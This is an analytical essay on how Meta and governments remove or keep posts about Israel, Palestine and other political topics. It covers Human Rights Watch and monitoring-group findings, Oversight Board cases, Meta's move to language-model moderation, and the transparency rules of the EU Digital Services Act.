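When war broke out in October 2023, Human Rights Watch asked social media users to send in posts about Israel and Palestine that platforms had suppressed. The request was in English, Arabic and Hebrew and invited every viewpoint. Researchers reviewed 1,285 reports received by 28 November, along with several public cases. They discarded those with too little evidence and any they judged to incite violence, discrimination or hostility, which left 1,050 Instagram and Facebook cases from more than 60 countries. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestinians.

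That ratio of 1,049 to 1 does not measure bias. Far more people may have posted in support of Palestinians than of Israel, and supporters of Israel may be less inclined to write to an organisation that accuses the Israeli government of apartheid. Human Rights Watch itself warns that the cases do not necessarily reflect the overall distribution. The total does not give an error rate either, because the 1,050 cases include no correct removals and could come from 2,000 wrongful removals or from two million.

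Most of the content in the collection was in English, so poor handling of Palestinian Arabic cannot explain most of the mistakes. Meta cited its spam rule most often. It removed comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now" as spam, perhaps because thousands of people were posting the same few words. It cited its rules on hate speech, bullying and incitement much less often, though it cited bullying when it removed a post asking how anyone could justify killing babies and innocent civilians. Much of what users experienced as censorship of political criticism therefore had little to do with hate speech classifiers, and a better classifier would not have prevented it.

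In hundreds of other cases, a neutral mention of Hamas triggered the rule on dangerous organisations. Instagram removed a repost from the Arabic service of the Turkish broadcaster TRT, in which Gaza's health ministry said that Israeli forces had ordered a children's hospital to evacuate. The removal closely resembled the Al Jazeera mistake of 2021 and came a year after BSR's review.

Human Rights Watch blames Meta's heavy reliance on automation for many of the removals. Users' accounts partly support this. One user said that comments at first disappeared after a few hours, and by the next day almost instantly, too fast for a human moderator. But screenshots seldom show whether a classifier, a spam filter or a person made the decision, and Meta did not publish error rates for its automated tools.

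Meta publicly answered that a thousand examples, out of the enormous amount posted about the war, did not prove systemic censorship. This is correct as a point about rates, but it doesn't show that the rate was low, and only Meta had the data to calculate it. Meta told Human Rights Watch that its staff were considering context in hostage videos and could make exceptions for newsworthy posts. The strongest reason to call the problem systemic is that the same mistakes recurred in many countries, often with the same slogan or picture, although recurring mistakes can still be rare.

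In more than 300 cases, users showed that they had been unable to appeal. Some also sent Human Rights Watch examples of abuse that Instagram had left up after they reported it, such as the comment "Make Gaza a parking lot". These examples are incidental because Human Rights Watch did not study missed hostility, but they suggest that the same users experienced both wrongful enforcement and a failure to remove abuse.

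### Groups that search for missed hostility

Organisations that monitor hatred of one community mostly look for hateful content that platforms miss. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Antisemitic Admins* describes an experiment in ten pro-Palestinian Facebook groups with about 300,000 members. Researchers chose these groups because they contained antisemitic posts, some of them written by the groups' administrators. The researchers reported 100 posts to Facebook from a test account, and a week later 99 were still up, including one that called Hitler a hero and asked God for another.

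They reported 42 other items to the groups' volunteer administrators, who left 76% of them up. Eight of the ten groups banned the account that had complained. Facebook relies on these volunteers to enforce its rules in groups, so a member who objects to antisemitism may lose access to the group while the person who posted it keeps posting.

The 99% figure covers only posts that were reported to Facebook, so it doesn't measure the share of all antisemitic posts that Facebook misses. If software had already deleted 900 of 1,000 hostile posts, researchers would find only the other 100. If Facebook then ignored 99 of their reports, it would have missed 9.9% of the original 1,000. The experiment also used a single account for these reports. Still, it is strong evidence that reporting achieved very little in these groups, at a time when Meta was describing user reports as part of its safety system.

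The Center for Countering Digital Hate campaigns to make platforms lose money and reputation for hosting hate, so striking figures help its cause. It is open about how it selected the groups, and acknowledges that most posts in them were political criticism and solidarity. It used the IHRA definition of antisemitism. Most of its published examples, such as claims that Jews are subhuman, would count as antisemitic under any definition. Another example, a picture of Israel's prime minister as Hitler with a swastika inside a Star of David, is more open to dispute.

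CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit in Tel Aviv, monitors posts in English and Arabic with AI tools and also uses the IHRA definition. Its analysts check what the software finds, report it to platforms and publish verified posts in an open database. Recent examples include an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with a juice box emoji standing for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews", and an Arabic post praising an attacker, with dots between the letters to evade filters. Word lists would miss both, and a text classifier would detect almost nothing in the first.

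CyberWell is a "trusted partner" of Meta, TikTok and YouTube, which gives it a direct channel for reports. It also develops datasets and evaluation tools for platforms. It advises companies to work with subject experts, which is the kind of service it provides. A platform could use CyberWell's database to test a classifier's recall, but to measure false positives it would also need an equally careful collection of harmless posts about Jews and Israel.

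Palestinians and Muslims also have monitoring groups. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation, has documented wrongful removals for years and also tracks hostile speech in Hebrew. Human Rights Watch consulted it while preparing its study, so their findings are not fully independent. In Britain, Tell MAMA records anti-Muslim abuse reported by victims and witnesses. Its totals depend on how many people know about the service and trust it, so they can rise after a publicity campaign even if abuse has not. Differences between groups' totals mostly reflect their methods and are a poor guide to whether Jews or Muslims face more hostility.

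### Two posts about governments

Two Oversight Board decisions from 2021 detail how criticism of those in power was removed. In both cases, software worsened the consequences of a human mistake.

The Oversight Board's *Punjabi concern over the RSS in India* is about a post from November 2020, during mass protests by Indian farmers. A user shared a 17-minute interview from a Punjabi-language media outlet. In accompanying text, the user accused the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation with close ties to India's ruling party, of threatening to kill Sikhs, as mobs had done in 1984, and accused Prime Minister Narendra Modi of planning a genocide.

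Fewer than 500 people had seen the post when one of them reported it for "terrorism". A human moderator removed it under the rule on dangerous organisations, and software restricted the account of the user who had posted it. Facebook told this user it could not consider an appeal because the pandemic had reduced its staff. Facebook restored the post only after the Board selected the case.

The rule could not have applied, because neither the RSS nor anyone else in the post was on Facebook's list, and the user was condemning them. The only group the post praised was the farmers. Facebook could not say which words had led to the removal. It blamed the video's length and complexity, and admitted that moderators do not always have time to watch a whole video. The user may well have been wrong about a planned genocide, but was accusing politicians on behalf of a religious minority. The Board asked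 Facebook to publish error rates by country and language, so that outsiders could see whether such mistakes particularly affected minorities.

In the Oversight Board's *Myanmar bot* case, Facebook had removed a post under its hate speech rule. The user wrote the post in April 2021, two months after the army seized power in Myanmar, and suggested ways to cut off the new regime's money. Facebook translated one passage as saying that "the fucking Chinese" had tortured the people of Hong Kong. About half a million people saw the post, and nobody reported it.

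Its removal began with the production of training data:

1. Software picked out a shared copy of the post as part of a sample for training a classifier.
2. A human moderator labelled the copy as hate speech, and Facebook deleted it.
3. A program called the Administrative Action Bot found the original and put it in the queue for review.
4. Two more moderators judged the original to be hate speech, and Facebook removed it.
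5. The user appealed, and a fourth moderator agreed with the others.

The Burmese word "ta-yote" can mean either China or Chinese people. Under an unpublished practice, Facebook assumed that an insult covered the people unless the user made clear that it meant only the state. Facebook had reason for caution, given reports of growing hostility to Chinese people in Myanmar and of an arson attack on a Chinese-financed factory. But the Board's two translators had no doubt that the user meant the state. The passage was about China's financial policy, and the rest of the post was about funding the army. The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post.

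Four Burmese-speaking moderators judged criticism of the Chinese state to be hatred of Chinese people, and the Board found that all four were wrong. A classifier trained on the first moderator's label would learn the same error. The case concerned nationality, but this confusion can arise wherever one word covers both a government and a people, or both a clergy and its believers.

### Language models take over from moderators

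Five years later, Meta is replacing much of this human work with language models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) promises a gradual change. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before, and are supposed to understand local slang and code words better. People will still write the policies, test the models and make the hardest decisions. Meta says a model takes over only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods.

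By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a Financial Times report described in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to have AI handle 90% of tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. Some insiders complained that the models were blocking or hiding harmless posts and that there were too few measures of their performance, but Meta rejected the criticism.

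In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI moderation models had trouble with nuance, especially in languages other than English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports their complaint that wrongful removals had become harder to correct. Some teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff, according to a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). The employees' accounts contain no error rates, and people whose colleagues have been laid off have reason to think badly of the replacement. But they know how difficult cases are handled, which an average error rate can conceal.

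Meta replied that in its latest tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. These are averages, so they do not show whether the improvement holds for every kind of decision. Suppose human moderators make 1,000 mistakes, 900 about scams and 100 about hateful conduct. If the models make 720 about scams and 150 about hateful conduct, the total falls by 13% while mistakes about hateful conduct rise by half. The results that Meta published by subject in March covered scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but not hate speech.

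It also matters which decisions are treated as correct. Meta compares the models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and heise reports that Meta trained them partly on human decisions about appeals. In the Burmese case, a model that agreed with the reviewers at every stage, including the appeal, would have removed the post without making a mistake by this standard. Models may still do some of this work better than a hurried moderator. A current model can process the transcript of a 17-minute Punjabi interview within seconds, and it would probably notice that the speaker was criticising the RSS.

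The Oversight Board may provide an independent assessment of Meta's new system. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) opened a research project on 1 October, and the Board has early, confidential access to the system for this work. It plans to publish guidance for the whole industry, and has asked for evidence on how the models compare with older classifiers and human moderators, how they perform in languages with little training data, and how to audit them. The Board welcomed the possibility of fewer wrongful removals, but is concerned about bias, invented output, coded language, sarcasm and whether the system can be trusted in a crisis.

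Confidential access could produce the kind of evidence that BSR's review lacked, provided Meta lets the Board publish error rates by language and type of post. Both CyberWell, which mainly wants more hostile posts removed, and Human Rights Watch, which wants fewer political posts removed, need these figures. In its response to the Board, CyberWell asked for regular reporting of error rates and appeals, and Human Rights Watch has criticised the same gap in Meta's data.

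### Governments that ask for removals and read posts

Governments also influence what platforms remove. The Cyber Unit in Israel's State Attorney's Office reports posts to platforms as violations of the platforms' own rules, without going to court. According to Human Rights Watch, the unit made 5,990 such requests in 2021, around 90% of them to Facebook and Instagram, and platforms complied with 82%. That year, Meta reported restricting only 291 items in Israel under local law. Meta's count of legal restrictions therefore leaves out most of the government's requests.

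In the first weeks of the war in 2023, the Israeli authorities sent another 9,500 requests, and platforms reportedly complied with 94%. A high rate could mean that officials were good at finding posts that broke the rules or that platforms were reluctant to refuse requests, and nobody can tell which without seeing the posts. When a platform removes a post under its own rules, the removal also applies worldwide and the user does not learn that a government was involved, while a legal order usually affects one country. Meta agreed in 2021 to publish figures on these requests, but in December 2025 it was still building the system to count them.

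In the United States, the government has searched posts itself. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and to revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. This is a particularly bad use for an imperfect classifier. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 students support Hamas, and that the software finds 45 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 500 students by mistake, or eleven for every correct flag. Those students could lose the right to stay in the country, which is a more serious harm than having a post wrongly hidden by a platform.

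William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation because of pro-Palestinian speech. Associations of university teachers and Middle East scholars had brought the case. The ruling concerned the government's purpose, so it would apply equally to a program that identified such speech without error. If the speech is lawful political criticism, more reliable detection would worsen the violation.

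### What European law makes platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms to disclose some of the information that outside reviewers have asked for. Platforms must tell a user why they restricted a post and whether software detected it or made the decision. They may not use software alone to decide a user's complaint, so the software-only rejection in the Al-Shifa hospital case would not satisfy this rule. Their regular public reports must describe how they use automation in moderation and include indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language.

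The duty is useful but leaves large gaps. Arabic, Hebrew, Punjabi, Urdu and Burmese are not official EU languages, so the breakdown omits them. Of the languages in which the best-documented mistakes about Palestinians, Sikhs and the Taliban occurred, it covers only English. The law also does not require separate error rates for posts about each religion or for criticism of governments.

A platform may also choose an indicator that is easy to collect, such as the share of automated removals it later reverses. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 200 of them by mistake. If 40 of those 200 users appeal and 30 succeed, the platform has reversed 3% of its removals, although 20% were wrong. A broken appeal button, like the one many users described to Human Rights Watch, would lower the figure further. The figure also excludes hostile posts that the software never flagged.
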